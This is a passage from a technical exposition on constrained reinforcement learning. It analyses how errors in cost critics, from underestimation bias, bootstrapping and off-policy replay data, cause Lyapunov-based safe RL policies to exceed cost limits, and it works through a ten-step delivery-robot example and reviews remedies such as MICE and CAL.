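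Now let the critic put the fast action 0.14 too low at every step and get everything else right. The baseline never goes fast, so D̂_B(x0) is still 0.2 and ε̂ is still 0.08. But the estimated difference between the actions is only 0.14:

0.14 p ≤ 0.08, so p ≤ 0.571

The true cost is 10 × (0.02 + 0.28 × 0.571) = 1.8, which is 80 per cent over the limit. The residual bound gives the same excess of 0.8. At each step b is −0.14 for the fast action and 0 for the slow one, so its expected sum along the new policy's path is 10 × 0.571 × (−0.14) = −0.8.

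In the next case, every value is 0.14 too low, for both actions at all ten steps. The estimated difference between fast and slow is correct, but the estimate of the baseline's total cost falls to 0.06, which raises ε̂ to 0.094. The fast action then has a probability of 0.094/0.28 = 0.336, and the true cost is 1.14. The excess over the limit equals the error in a single value, even though twice as many values are wrong as before.

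The 0.14 comes from the residual b at the last step. At each of the first nine steps, the estimates for the current and next states are both 0.14 too low, so the errors cancel and b is zero. At the tenth step, the next state is the end of the episode, where the algorithm sets the value to zero instead of using the network's estimate. That value has no error to cancel the one in the current state's estimate, so b is −0.14.

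A faulty length network can have a similar effect. If the cost network were exact but the length network output 80 per cent of the true number of steps left, ε̂ would be 0.8/8 = 0.1. Each b_T would be −0.2 and each b would be −0.02, for an excess of 0.2.

### The same bound in terms of value errors

The example suggests rewriting the bound with errors in the values themselves. Let e(x,a) = Q̂_L(x,a) − Q_L(x,a), where Q_L is the exact allowance computed with the same ε̂. Subtracting the exact identity for Q_L from the definition of b gives

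b(x,a) = e(x,a) − E[π_B·e(x')]

Here π_B·e(x') is the average error at the next state over the baseline's actions. Along the new policy's path, state x_t contributes twice to the sum of residuals: once with the new policy's average error, π·e(x_t), and once, from the step before, with the baseline's average error subtracted. Only x0 has no step before it. Collecting the terms gives

excess cost ≤ −π_B·e(x0) + E_π[Σ_t (π_B − π)·e(x_t)]

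The first term is the error in the baseline's estimated cost at the start, which sets the budget. The second term adds up, over the whole episode, how much more the critic underestimates the cost of the new policy's actions than the cost of the baseline's. The appendix to *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contains a similar lemma that compares two policies using an arbitrary function in place of one policy's value.

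If the error is the same for all actions in each state, (π_B − π)·e is zero, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. This holds even if the error varies widely from state to state. Only the first term then remains, so the critic's error counts once, however long the episode is. An error that differs between actions enters the second term and counts again at every step.

In the ten-step example, six simple error patterns give the following results.

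| Error in the critic | ε̂ | Probability of going fast | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.080 | 0.286 | 1.00 |
| All values 0.14 too low | 0.094 | 0.336 | 1.14 |
| All values 0.14 too high | 0.066 | 0.236 | 0.86 |
| Only the fast action, 0.14 too low | 0.080 | 0.571 | 1.80 |
| Only the slow action, 0.14 too low | 0.094 | 0.224 | 0.83 |
| Only the slow action, 0.14 too high | 0.066 | 0.471 | 1.52 |

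Counterintuitively, the last two rows show the new policy exceeding the limit when the critic overestimates only the slow action's cost, but not when it underestimates it. Underestimating that cost makes the budget too large, but it also makes going fast look worse by comparison. The second effect is larger, so the new policy ends up well within the limit. Overestimating the cost shrinks the budget, but it makes going fast look better by comparison, and the robot exceeds the limit by 52 per cent. Although no value in the overestimating critic is too low, its residuals for the fast action are negative at the first nine steps, because the correct estimate there is inconsistent with the inflated estimate at the next state.

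Adding a constant to the critic's output as a safety margin therefore helps only with the first term. It raises D̂_B(x0), which reduces the budget, but it doesn't change the comparison between actions.

Sikchi and colleagues measure the baseline's cost at x0 from complete episodes, which also affects only the first term. With enough episodes, −π_B·e(x0) disappears from the bound, and so does the excess of 0.14 in the second row of the table. The row for the underestimated fast action stays at 1.80. The last row gets worse, rising from 1.52 to 1.80, because overestimating the baseline's cost had made the budget smaller.

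The second term also depends on how much the policy changes. At a single state it is at most

TV(x) × (largest error − smallest error among the actions at x)

where TV(x) is, as before, the amount of probability that moves between actions. In the row for the underestimated fast action this is 0.571 × 0.14 = 0.08 per step, or 0.8 over the episode, so the formula is exact there. A new policy close to the baseline limits the damage from wrong comparisons, but does nothing about the error at the start.

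A bound based only on the size of the value errors is much weaker. Wagener and colleagues show that if every estimate is within δ of the exact value, no residual is below −(1 + γ)δ. The worst-case excess is then (1 + γ)δ/(1 − γ), which is 199δ for γ = 0.99, while a uniform error of the same size produces an excess of only δ. The worst case occurs only if the new policy never takes the baseline's actions and the critic overestimates all the baseline's actions by δ and underestimates the new policy's actions by δ. Real critics will usually fall somewhere in between, and δ alone does not determine where.

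### How fast the excess grows

The worst case is proportional to β, but the actual excess is not, because the error also changes how often the new policy takes the action. In the ten-step example, suppose the critic underestimates only the fast action, by some amount u. The permitted probability is 0.08/(0.28 − u) and

excess cost = 0.8 u / (0.28 − u)

An error of 0.05 leads to an excess of 0.17, an error of 0.10 to 0.44, and an error of 0.14 to 0.80. The excess reaches 2.0 at an error of 0.20, so the last 0.06 of error adds more to the excess than the first 0.14. Larger errors don't increase it further because the robot is already going fast all the time.

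The overrun depends on the critic's error relative to the true cost difference between the actions. If the critic's estimate is a fraction ρ of that difference, the policy uses 1/ρ times its budget, unless an action's probability reaches one first. For example, if the estimate is half the true difference, the policy uses twice its budget, so it exceeds a budget of 0.8 by 0.8.

Longer episodes therefore do not always increase the overrun. If the trip is lengthened to 100 steps, with the baseline's total cost still 0.2 and the fast action still 0.28 more expensive than the slow one, ε falls to 0.008 and the robot may go fast on 2.9 per cent of its steps. Underestimating the fast action's cost by 0.14 doubles that share to 5.7 per cent, and the true total cost is again 1.8. The worst-case bound, β times the episode length, grows from 1.4 to 14 because it is calculated as if the new policy took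 the underestimated action at every step, which the small ε prevents.

Actions that differ only slightly in cost are a bigger problem in long episodes. Suppose the 100-step trip also offers a brisk pace that costs 0.02 more per step than going slowly, and the robot chooses only between these two. With an exact critic, the robot can walk briskly on up to 40 per cent of steps. If the critic underestimates the cost of the brisk pace by 0.015, the estimated difference is 0.005, below the ceiling of 0.008, so the robot may walk briskly all the time. Its true cost is then 0.2 + 100 × 0.02 = 2.2, more than twice the limit. This error is about a tenth the size of the earlier one but does more damage, because it cancels most of a small cost difference that recurs at every step.

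Chow and colleagues suggest lowering the limit as a remedy. The residual bound then starts from a smaller number, so a reduction equal to the summed negative residuals is always enough to keep the policy feasible. A smaller reduction is sometimes enough, because the lower limit also makes the policy take the underestimated action less often. When the estimate for the fast action is 0.14 too low on the ten-step trip, the robot's true cost is 0.2 plus twice the estimated budget, so a limit of 0.6 brings it to exactly 1. For a uniform error of the same size, the right limit is 0.86. Choosing between these limits requires knowing how the critic's errors differ between actions.

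## Why do temporal-difference estimates of cost tend to come out too low?

Researchers who compare cost critics with real episodes have mostly found the estimates too low, especially early in training. This bias does more harm than errors spread evenly around the true cost, because residuals of opposite sign cancel along the new policy's path. The bias comes partly from how TD learning fits the critic and partly from how the algorithm then uses the critic to choose actions.

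### Noise, limited networks and bootstrapping

A critic learns from a finite number of transitions, so its estimates contain sampling noise. Suppose an action carries a robot onto an obstacle one time in 20, hitting the obstacle has a cost of 1, and nothing else in the episode has a cost. The true cost value of the action is 0.05. If the replay buffer holds ten attempts at the action, their average cost has a 60 per cent chance of being 0 and is otherwise at least 0.1. This average is unbiased, but when costs are rare, most individual estimates are too low and a few are far too high.

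More data reduces sampling noise but does not help a network that cannot distinguish two states. Suppose the network gives the same value to a harmless state with a true cost of 0.1 and a dangerous one with a true cost of 0.9, and the harmless state makes up 90 per cent of the data. The least-squares value for both is 0.18, which is 0.08 too high for the harmless state and 0.72 too low for the dangerous one. These errors average to zero over the data, but the estimate will be too low on average for a policy that visits the dangerous state more often than the data did.

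The third source of error is bootstrapping, which uses the critic's own estimates as targets. A wrong value at one state becomes the target for the states before it, so even small residuals add up over an episode.

Bootstrapping also tends to make estimates too low at the start of training. A new network's outputs are usually close to zero, while constraint costs are never negative, and each update of the target network adds roughly one more step of cost. If every step costs the same and γ = 0.99, a critic that starts at zero and fits its targets perfectly predicts about 40 per cent of the total cost after 50 target updates and 63 per cent after 100.

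### Why a low training loss proves little

The TD error of a single recorded transition is the target minus the estimate:

δ = d(x) + Σ_a' π_k(a'|x') Q̂_D(x',a') − Q̂_D(x,a)

Averaged over the possible next states, δ equals −b(x,a), the residual with its sign reversed. A single transition also contains the luck of which next state came up, so

E[δ²] = b² + (variance of the target)

In the obstacle example, a perfect critic has a mean squared TD error of 0.0475, all of it from transition noise. A critic that outputs 0 for the action, and so misses the danger completely, has an error of 0.05. The difference would be hard to notice in the training loss, but over 100 such steps the second critic's estimates leave out five expected obstacle hits.

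The residual at a single state-action pair can be large even when the average squared residual is small and accurately measured. If the average is m, a pair that makes up a share w of the data can have a residual as large as √(m/w). For m = 0.001 and a pair that occurs once in 10,000 transitions, this is 3.2 obstacle hits, more than three times the stricter grid-world limit. The average places no bound on the residual of a pair that never occurs in the data.

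Transition noise can also push the estimate up. The pseudo-code that Chow and colleagues give for safe DQN weights each stored transition by its TD error, so that the critic learns more from surprising experience. (In their experiments they drew the batches uniformly.) If the weight is proportional to the size of the error and nothing corrects for it, the estimate q in the obstacle example settles where

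0.05 (1 − q)² = 0.95 q²

which gives q = 0.19, nearly four times the true cost. The rare hits have the largest errors even when the critic is right, so they get too much weight.

### Choosing the action that looks cheapest

Now suppose four actions all carry the one-in-20 risk, and the buffer holds ten tries of each. Each estimate is unbiased, but there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of the four is exactly zero. An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated cost will nearly always pick one whose estimated cost is zero, although its true cost is 0.05.

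The same happens with other kinds of noise. If the actions are equally costly and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest of two estimates is on average 0.056 too low, the lowest of four 0.10 and the lowest of ten 0.15. In general,

E[min_a Q̂(x,a)] ≤ min_a Q(x,a)

for any estimates that are unbiased before the choice. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, and Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, both start from this inequality, which Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz discussed in 1993.

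If Q-learning were applied directly to the constraint cost, the TD target would include a minimum over actions, and every update would pass the resulting downward bias on to earlier states. Safe DQN's cost target takes no minimum, so the bias has to enter through the policy improvement step.

Suppose the ten-step delivery robot has a cost limit of 1, and its fast action truly costs 0.28 more than the slow one. The critic's estimate of the fast action's cost is equally likely to be 0.10 too low or 0.10 too high, so it is correct on average. When the estimate is too low, the robot goes fast on 44 per cent of steps and its true cost is 1.44. When it is too high, the robot goes fast on 21 per cent of steps and its true cost is 0.79. The average true cost is 1.12, which is over the limit even though the critic is unbiased, because the robot uses the fast action more when the critic underestimates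 its cost.

This kind of selection happens only where the cost constraint influences the choice of action. At states where the action with the best task value already satisfies the constraint, the multiplier λ(x) is zero and errors in the cost critic do not affect the policy. Wu and colleagues state the same condition for Lagrangian methods, where the policy lowers the estimated cost only while the Lagrange multiplier is positive.

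Whether the bias builds up over several rounds depends on how quickly new data correct the critic. The new policy becomes the next baseline, and the critic usually keeps its weights. Its targets now average over actions that the last policy update favored partly because their cost estimates were low, so the targets are too low as well. But the agent also takes those actions more often and records their actual costs. In the grid-world experiments, it collected 5,000 new steps between baseline changes. Overestimates are not corrected this way, because the agent avoids those actions.

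### Comparing critics with real episodes

Gao and colleagues measured the bias in CPO and in PID Lagrangian, a method that adjusts the penalty on constraint cost with a feedback controller. For various states during training, they compared the critic's estimate with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Averaging that many episodes gives a precise reference value. If the cost of one episode has a standard deviation of 10, for example, the average has a standard error of about 0.3. The critics' estimates were consistently and significantly too low in every environment shown. They plot the gap over training but give no figures for its size.

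They did not test safe DQN, safe DPI, SDDPG or SPPO. The CPO result is the closest to SPPO, which enforces the same averaged constraint, but CPO is not a Lyapunov algorithm.

The cause of the gap is also less certain than Gao and colleagues suggest. Their first argument depends on a minimum in the TD target, but their implementation on top of CPO and PID Lagrangian uses networks that estimate the value of a state under the current policy, without taking a minimum over next actions. Their second argument, adapted from the TD3 algorithm, does fit this implementation, because when a policy is over the limit, the update moves it towards actions with low cost estimates. However, this argument holds only if the critic's estimates are not already too high on average. Low estimates could also come from a critic that starts near zero and learns slowly, and the measurements do not separate the two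 effects.

It is even harder to show that underestimated values cause constraint violations. If CPO takes the current policy's total cost from complete episodes, a critic that underestimates cost by the same amount everywhere does not loosen the constraint. In that case, underestimation can cause violations only if it is larger for some states or actions than for others, and a plot of the average gap does not show those differences.

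Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison for SAC-Lagrangian, which, like safe DQN and SDDPG, learns from replayed data. They approximated the true cost by averaging 100 episodes, and found that the algorithm severely underestimated cost and complied poorly with the limit on two simulated tasks. They also point out that reward estimates can be far off and still be useful if they rank the actions correctly, whereas cost estimates have to be compared with a fixed limit.

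Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, compared critic outputs with recorded evaluation episodes on five navigation tasks with sparse costs, over ten training runs. Early in training, the estimates were too low and the policies exceeded the cost limit. Later, the critics of the older methods became too pessimistic or unstable, while the bias of the new method, COX-Q, approached zero. The older methods all had some form of pessimism built in, but it did not prevent the early underestimates. Li and colleagues conclude that in tasks with sparse costs, the low estimates are a bigger obstacle than the way the agent explores.

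### Adding a cost for remembered danger

Gao and colleagues' remedy is called MICE, for memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation. It stores states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. When the agent reaches a new state, MICE finds the ten most similar states in this memory and computes an extra, "intrinsic" cost:

c_I(x) = √( Σ_i ξ / (distance_i² + ξ) ), with ξ = 0.001

An exact match adds 1 to the sum, while a state at distance 0.1 adds only 0.09, so the extra cost is concentrated near remembered dangerous states. MICE normalises this extra cost, multiplies it by a factor β, and adds it to the real cost in the critic's target. This raises the estimates where underestimation is most dangerous and leaves them almost unchanged elsewhere.

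To avoid overshooting, MICE adjusts β after each update:

β_new = max{ γⁿ (β − α · bias / c_I), 0 }

Here n is the number of updates so far, α is the critic's step size, and the bias is the critic's estimate minus the discounted cost observed in sampled episodes. A negative bias raises β, while the factor γⁿ shrinks β. If the bias is zero and γ = 0.99, β falls to about one per cent of its starting value after 30 updates.

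The convergence proof also depends on this decay. The critic converges to the true value because the correction disappears, so the theorem cannot show that MICE removes a lasting bias. The proof also assumes a finite environment, values stored in a table, and infinitely many visits to every state and action, so it does not cover the neural networks used in the experiments.

Gao and colleagues tested MICE with a limit of 25 and six runs per method. They report no violations during training on four locomotion tasks with a speed limit. PID Lagrangian exceeded the limit on two of these, the half-cheetah and the ant. On four navigation tasks, MICE reduced violations while matching or improving on the other methods' returns. CPO exceeded the limit on the navigation task where a car drives to a goal. On two harder tasks, where the robot must press buttons among moving hazards, MICE kept to the limit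 better than CPO did and earned similar returns. These results, too, appear as learning curves without violation counts.

When Gao and colleagues replaced MICE's intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, returns fell, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3. As the previous section showed, a constant does little to correct comparisons between actions. That does not explain why 5 led to more violations than 3, but with so few runs the difference could be chance.

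Training two cost critics and using the higher of their estimates, a method adapted from TD3, reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it. For independent errors with standard deviation σ, the higher of two estimates is on average 0.56σ too high. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the upward shift is only 0.18σ, so two critics that make similar mistakes reduce the underestimation only slightly.

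### What the MICE bound guarantees

Gao and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the next policy can cost. In the notation used here it reads

D_π(x0) ≤ d0 − I + √(2φ) γ A_max / (1 − γ)²

I is the expected total of the weighted intrinsic cost along the new policy's path. φ limits how far the policy may move in one update. A_max is the largest amount, across all states, by which the new policy's actions raise or lower the expected cost on average. Apart from I, this bound is the same as CPO's.

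With the experimental settings, φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term equals 1,400 times A_max. An A_max of 0.1 would allow an excess of 140, less whatever the term in I subtracts. If no step costs more than 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound would not rule out any policy.

The bound also assumes that the old policy's total cost and A_max are exact and that the new policy satisfies the averaged constraint exactly, so it has no term for the critic error that MICE is meant to correct. The constraint subtracts an intrinsic cost averaged over the states that the old policy visits, but the proof wrongly replaces this with I, which is computed under the new policy. If the new policy visits states remembered as dangerous more often, I is larger than the amount subtracted, and the stated bound is too low.

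### When the estimates are too high

Most overestimates in this literature are deliberate. Wu and colleagues train several cost critics and estimate the cost as their average plus k times their standard deviation. Setting k = 2 turned SAC-Lagrangian's underestimates into overestimates and improved compliance, but in further tests too large a k reduced the reward. The method depends on the critics' estimates differing where they are wrong. On a navigation task with sparse costs, it did not overestimate costs early in training, which they attribute to the sparsity. Critics that all start near zero and have been trained on few costs will give similar estimates even when those estimates are wrong.

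Researchers also differ on which error to guard against. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), a method for learning from a fixed dataset, raises the estimated cost of unsafe and unfamiliar actions. *Safety Modulation* (2025) averages its target over the policy's actions, as safe DQN does, but adds a penalty against overestimating future risk. If the critic's estimates are already too low, such a penalty could make the error larger.

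In a Lyapunov method, overestimates waste budget. If the delivery robot's critic overestimates the cost of the fast action by 0.14, the robot goes fast on 19 per cent of steps instead of 29. If it overestimates the baseline's total cost by 0.8, the unused budget appears to be zero and the robot cannot go fast any more often than before. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) acknowledges the same drawback in its own pessimistic critics, which narrow the set of policies that the algorithm treats as safe.

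*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that pessimistic cost estimates can reduce performance, but do not always do so. Its shield uses pessimistic cost critics to steer a trained policy away from actions that would exceed the remaining budget. On a simulated half-cheetah, the shield lowered the average cost from 1.84 to 0.35 and the return by 39 per cent. Much of the cost reduction was more than the limits required, because the budgets were spread evenly from 0 to 5. The paper suggests that the shield was too cautious because of errors in predicting the next state, which were largest on this task. On a simulated ant, the same shield cut the cost by 74 per cent and raised the return by 31 per cent.

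Pessimism about cost can also combine badly with pessimism about reward. Suppose one network predicts a return of 10 and a cost of 4 for an action, and another predicts a return of 6 and a cost of 2. Taking the worse figure for each gives a return of 6 and a cost of 4, a combination that neither network predicts. *COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) keeps the pessimistic cost estimate but uses the correlation between the cost and reward errors to make the reward estimate less pessimistic.

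## What does training on old data add to the error?

Safe DQN and safe DPI train the cost critic on a replay buffer that holds transitions from many earlier policies, and SDDPG can do the same. Even with fresh data, the policy step would favour actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Old data can make this worse by leaving the critic least accurate on the states and actions the new policy visits.

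### Correct targets, wrong weights

The immediate result of an action doesn't depend on which policy chose it, and the TD target uses the current baseline's action probabilities from the next state onwards. The average target for a given pair (x,a) is therefore the same for old and new data, so the critic needs no importance weights (factors that correct for one policy taking an action more often than another). Targets that add up several recorded steps do need these weights, because the old policy chose the actions from the second step onwards.

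The composition of the buffer affects the result unless the critic stores a separate value for every pair and every pair occurs infinitely often. A neural network uses the same weights for all pairs, so a least-squares fit favors the pairs that occur most often. Rare pairs also have noisier estimates. The excess cost depends on the residuals along the new policy's path, which may consist largely of rare pairs. Reweighting the buffer to match the pairs the new policy visits would remove the mismatch, but the new policy doesn't exist until the algorithm has trained the critic.

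### The visit-frequency ratio

Let μ(x,a) be the share of the buffer that a pair makes up, and ν(x,a) its share of the new policy's steps. If the new policy satisfies the estimated constraint, its excess cost is at most the expected episode length times the average of −b under ν. Replacing −b with |b|, and then multiplying and dividing by μ, gives

excess cost ≤ (expected episode length) × (largest ν/μ) × (mean |b| over the buffer)

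With discounting, 1/(1 − γ) replaces the episode length and ν counts discounted visits.

In the ten-step delivery example, the critic underestimates the cost of the fast action by 0.14, and the new policy's true cost is 1.8. Suppose the fast action makes up 5 per cent of the data at each step. The mean absolute residual over the buffer is then only 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.007. But the new policy takes the fast action on 57.1 per cent of its steps, 11.4 times as often as in the data. Multiplying the residual by this ratio and by the number of steps gives 10 × 11.4 × 0.007 ≈ 0.8, which is the actual excess.

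The bound is exact here because the only non-zero residual belongs to the action with the largest ratio. The same mean residual, spread evenly over all the data, could add at most 0.07. Since training minimises squared errors, a bound that uses the mean squared residual is also useful. The mean of |b| under the new policy is at most √(largest ratio × mean squared residual over the buffer). In the example, the mean squared residual is only 0.00098, but the bound on the excess is 1.06.

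Part of the ratio comes from the critic's own error. With an exact critic, the robot would go fast on 28.6 per cent of steps, for a ratio of 5.7. The critic's underestimate doubles that ratio.

Ratios also multiply when reaching a state takes several rare actions. Suppose the robot reaches a narrow doorway only by going fast three times in a row. If the stored policies went fast at random on 5 per cent of steps, one stored trip in 8,000 reached the doorway. The new policy reaches it on 19 per cent of trips, so the ratio for the doorway is about 1,500.

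### Actions missing from the data

The ratio is infinite if the new policy takes an action that the buffer doesn't contain at that state. The bound then doesn't restrict the excess, although the excess stays finite because no ten-step trip can have an expected cost above 3.0. If every stored action is slow, the critic can fit the data perfectly and still output any value for the fast action. If it gives the fast action the same value as the slow one, the estimated difference is zero, so the robot goes fast at every step and exceeds the limit by 2.0.

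Theoretical work on policy evaluation usually assumes that this problem does not arise. In *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025) assume coverage, meaning that every state-action pair the evaluated policy would visit has a positive share of the data. This is not enough for a Lyapunov method, because the evaluated policy is the baseline and the Lyapunov constraint also depends on the cost of actions the baseline never takes. If the baseline always goes slowly, data from a robot that always went slowly satisfy the assumption but don't show the cost of going fast.

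A buffer with 5 per cent fast actions left over from earlier exploration is better for comparing the fast and slow actions than any number of new trips by the slow baseline. Old data add to the error only where they cover the new policy's path worse than fresh data would.

### Old baselines in the buffer and in the critic

In the 2018 grid-world experiments, Chow and colleagues changed the baseline every 50 iterations, or 5,000 steps. If the buffer keeps everything, each baseline accounts for 5 per cent of the data by the end of the twentieth, so an action that only the newest baseline takes can make up at most 5 per cent. While the twentieth baseline is in use, training draws 64,000 transitions uniformly from the buffer, and only about 1,700 of them come from that baseline. About two-thirds or more of its 5,000 new transitions are therefore not used in training before the baseline changes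 again. Discarding old data would raise the share of new transitions, but it would also remove examples of rare actions that the current baseline avoids.

The critic's values can also be out of date, because the target networks lag behind the baseline. Suppose, in the ten-step example, that the critic is exact but one baseline behind. The first update has changed the policy from always going slowly to going fast on 28.6 per cent of steps, which uses the whole limit of 1. The old critic includes the extra cost of going fast only at the first step, because its values for later steps are those of a robot that always goes slowly. It therefore estimates the current baseline's cost as 0.28, which gives ε̂ = 0.072. The next policy then goes fast on 54.3 per cent of steps, at a true cost of 1.72. With an up-to-date critic, the policy would not have changed.

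There is a general limit on the damage from this kind of delay. Let π_old be the previous baseline and Q_old its exact cost value. With discounting, using Q_old for the current baseline leaves the residual

b(x,a) = −γ Σ_x' P(x'|x,a) (π_B − π_old)·Q_old(x')

If the last update satisfied the exact Lyapunov constraint, (π_B − π_old)·Q_old is at most ε_old at every state, where ε_old is the auxiliary cost used in that update. The excess is then at most γ ε_old/(1 − γ), which equals γ(d0 − D_old(x0)). A critic that is one baseline behind can add at most the budget the previous baseline left unused. The delay is most dangerous early in training, when a cautious starting policy leaves much of the budget unused.

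### When temporal-difference learning does not converge

TD learning with off-policy data and a function approximator may never settle on an estimate. Suppose a critic has a single weight w, and outputs w for one state and 2w for the next, after which the episode ends. Neither state has a cost, so the correct w is 0. An update at the first state moves w towards 2γw, which is almost twice w for γ = 0.99. An update at the second state moves w towards 0. An agent that collects fresh episodes visits both states equally often, so w converges. If fewer than about one update in five is at the second state, w grows without limit.

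Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, constructed the best-known example of such divergence. *High-probability sample complexities for policy evaluation with linear function approximation* (2023) reran this example 100 times. Averaged TD diverged to infinity, even though the true value was zero at every state. TDC, a variant that adds a gradient correction, reached an error below 0.01 after 100,000 iterations. Yao (2023), in *Baird Counterexample is Solved*, notes that gradient methods prevent the divergence but converge very slowly on this example.

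*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that TDC and its relative GTD converge to the TD fixed point, which can be a very poor estimate. *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* (Kolter, 2011) showed this with a two-state chain whose true values are 1 and 1.05. The critic's features can fit these values to within 0.001, and the chain spends half its time in each state. But as the share of data from the first state approaches about 71 per cent, the error of the TD solution grows without bound.

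Kolter's example includes a slightly negative reward, and constraint costs can't be negative, but the same calculation works with costs of 0 and 1. The true values are then 49.5 and 50.5, and the critic can match them to within 0.1 per cent. With equal data from both states, TD estimates the cost-free state's value at about 49.5. If 97 per cent of the data come from that state, the estimate rises to about 200. At 98 per cent, TD diverges, and solving directly for its fixed point gives about −330. When costs are rare, it is common for most of the buffer to come from cost-free states.

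Clipping the critic's output to between zero and the largest possible cost prevents infinite values, but the estimates can still be wrong. If the output is stuck at zero, for example, every action looks safe.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning by Bootstrapping the Covariate Shift* (2019) concludes that no general bound on the quality of the off-policy fixed point exists, even if the features can represent the true value exactly. Guarantees of accuracy, or at least of convergence, do exist in special cases:

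- Kolter proves an error bound for data distributions that satisfy a certain matrix inequality. It gets looser as the distribution moves away from the policy's own, and his algorithm reweights the samples to satisfy the inequality.
- *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) proves that TD converges on chains with equal long-run traffic in both directions between any two states. A robot travelling from a start to a goal doesn't fit this description.
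- *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) bounds the error when targets span enough steps. If fitting the features can magnify an error fivefold, γ = 0.99 requires at least 161 steps, and old data would then need importance weights over all of them.

Target networks are the usual way to stabilise deep reinforcement learning, and in the grid-world runs each target lasted for 100 training steps. Wu, Greenwald and Parr show that, for linear critics, TD solves the same system of equations with or without a target network, so a target network can't repair a bad fixed point. If some features are redundant, more updates per target can even cause divergence unless the learning rate falls. These results are all for linear critics, and neither the guarantees nor the counterexamples carry over directly to a neural network, whose features change during training.

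### Fresh episodes, importance weights or regression

Could the old data at least be used to check a proposed policy before the robot runs it? One way is to weight each stored trip by the product of ten ratios, one per step, between the new and old probabilities of the recorded action. The average squared ratio per step is

0.571²/0.05 + 0.429²/0.95 = 6.72

Over a whole trip, it takes roughly 6.72¹⁰, or about 190 million, old trips to provide as much information as one new trip. Evaluating the always-slow baseline from the same data takes only 1.7 old trips per new one. Importance weighting therefore works well for the baseline, whose cost is least in doubt, but needs far too much data for the policy that needs checking.

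Weighting single steps by ν/μ avoids the long product. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning by Bootstrapping the Covariate Shift* takes this approach, but the algorithm has to learn the ratio, which introduces further errors. Fitted evaluation uses no weights. It repeatedly computes targets, holds them fixed, and fits the network to them. Its variance is lower, but its accuracy depends on how well the data cover the states and actions the current policy visits, and on whether the network can represent each new set of targets.

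| Method | Requirement | Evaluating the new policy in the ten-step example |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh episodes | Running the policy | 100 trips give a standard error of 0.12 (if each cost is a single bump), but the trips cost 1.8 each on average |
| Importance weights on whole episodes | Known action probabilities, and no action missing from the data | About 190 million old trips are worth one new trip |
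| Weights on single steps | A finite visit-frequency ratio and a good estimate of it | About seven old steps are worth one new step |
| Fitted evaluation | A finite ratio and a suitable network | No weights, but the mean residual can count up to 11.4 times |

### Off-policy algorithms with a cost limit

Wu and colleagues (2024) partly attribute SAC-Lagrangian's low cost estimates to distribution shift, the mismatch between stored data and the current policy. In 2019, Chow and colleagues suspected that this mismatch made tight cost control harder for their DDPG variants. Gao and colleagues also found low estimates in CPO and PID Lagrangian, which use fresh data, so old data can't be the only cause. SAC-Lagrangian differs from those algorithms in other ways, so these measurements don't isolate the error from replay.

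CAL, the algorithm Wu and colleagues propose, combines the pessimistic critics described earlier with a quadratic penalty on estimated costs above the limit. The penalty keeps the policy from swinging back and forth across the limit, so new data accumulate close to where the policy goes. On two test tasks, the critics disagreed less as training went on. But without pessimism, CAL never reached a policy within the limit on two navigation tasks.

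Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on an advertising platform where the bidding policy could change only once a week, after another 51.2 million records had been collected. In the fourth week, CAL's rate of missing advertisers' return-on-investment targets was 17.3 per cent, compared with 19.5 to 23.1 per cent for four other methods. It also brought in more than twice the payments of the next best method. A 17 per cent violation rate is still high, though it measures something different from expected total cost.

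An agent trained on a fixed dataset can't try the actions missing from it, so *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) forces the critic's estimates for unsafe and unfamiliar actions above a threshold. The penalty weight that guarantees this depends on another visit-frequency ratio, between the dataset and the set of penalised actions. The more often a penalised state-action pair occurs in the data, the more the ordinary fit counteracts the penalty.

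Online methods can try the missing actions. ORAC, which James McCarthy and colleagues published in 2025, explores actions that might have higher reward and lower cost, but it doesn't limit the cost of exploring. COX-Q, a 2026 method by Li and colleagues, shortens an exploratory step when the critic predicts that it would exceed the cost limit. It also adjusts the maximum step size using the average cost in a buffer of recent data, which provides a nearly up-to-date check that doesn't depend on the critic. Li and colleagues acknowledge that shortening steps based on the critic's predictions assumes accurate cost estimates and doesn't control costs effectively early in training.

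In driving simulations by Li and colleagues, the benefit of reusing data outweighed the harm. They trained each method once, for 512,000 steps, and then tested it on 2,000 runs. At an intersection without traffic lights, a PPO-based method that uses only fresh data had 183 collisions, while SAC-Lagrangian and COX-Q, which reuse data, had 33 and 12. The PPO-based method also had the most collisions and off-road events during training, with 4,969, compared with 1,755 for SAC-Lagrangian and 1,123 for COX-Q. All of the methods still exceeded the cost limit of 0.01 per run. COX-Q's 12 collisions and two off-road events, at a cost of 10 each, average 0.07 per run, seven times the limit.

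## What happens if the baseline already breaks the limit?

When the critic underestimates cost, an update can produce a policy whose true cost exceeds the limit. The iterative algorithms then use this policy as the next baseline, although the feasibility proof requires a feasible baseline. The effect on the following policy depends on whether the critic's cost estimate also exceeds the limit and on how the code handles a negative budget.

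### The critic detects the violation

Take the ten-step delivery robot again, with d0 = 1 and expected costs of 0.02 for a slow step and 0.30 for a fast one. Suppose its baseline goes fast on 46.4 per cent of steps. This costs 0.15 per step and 1.5 per trip, so

ε = (1 − 1.5)/10 = −0.05

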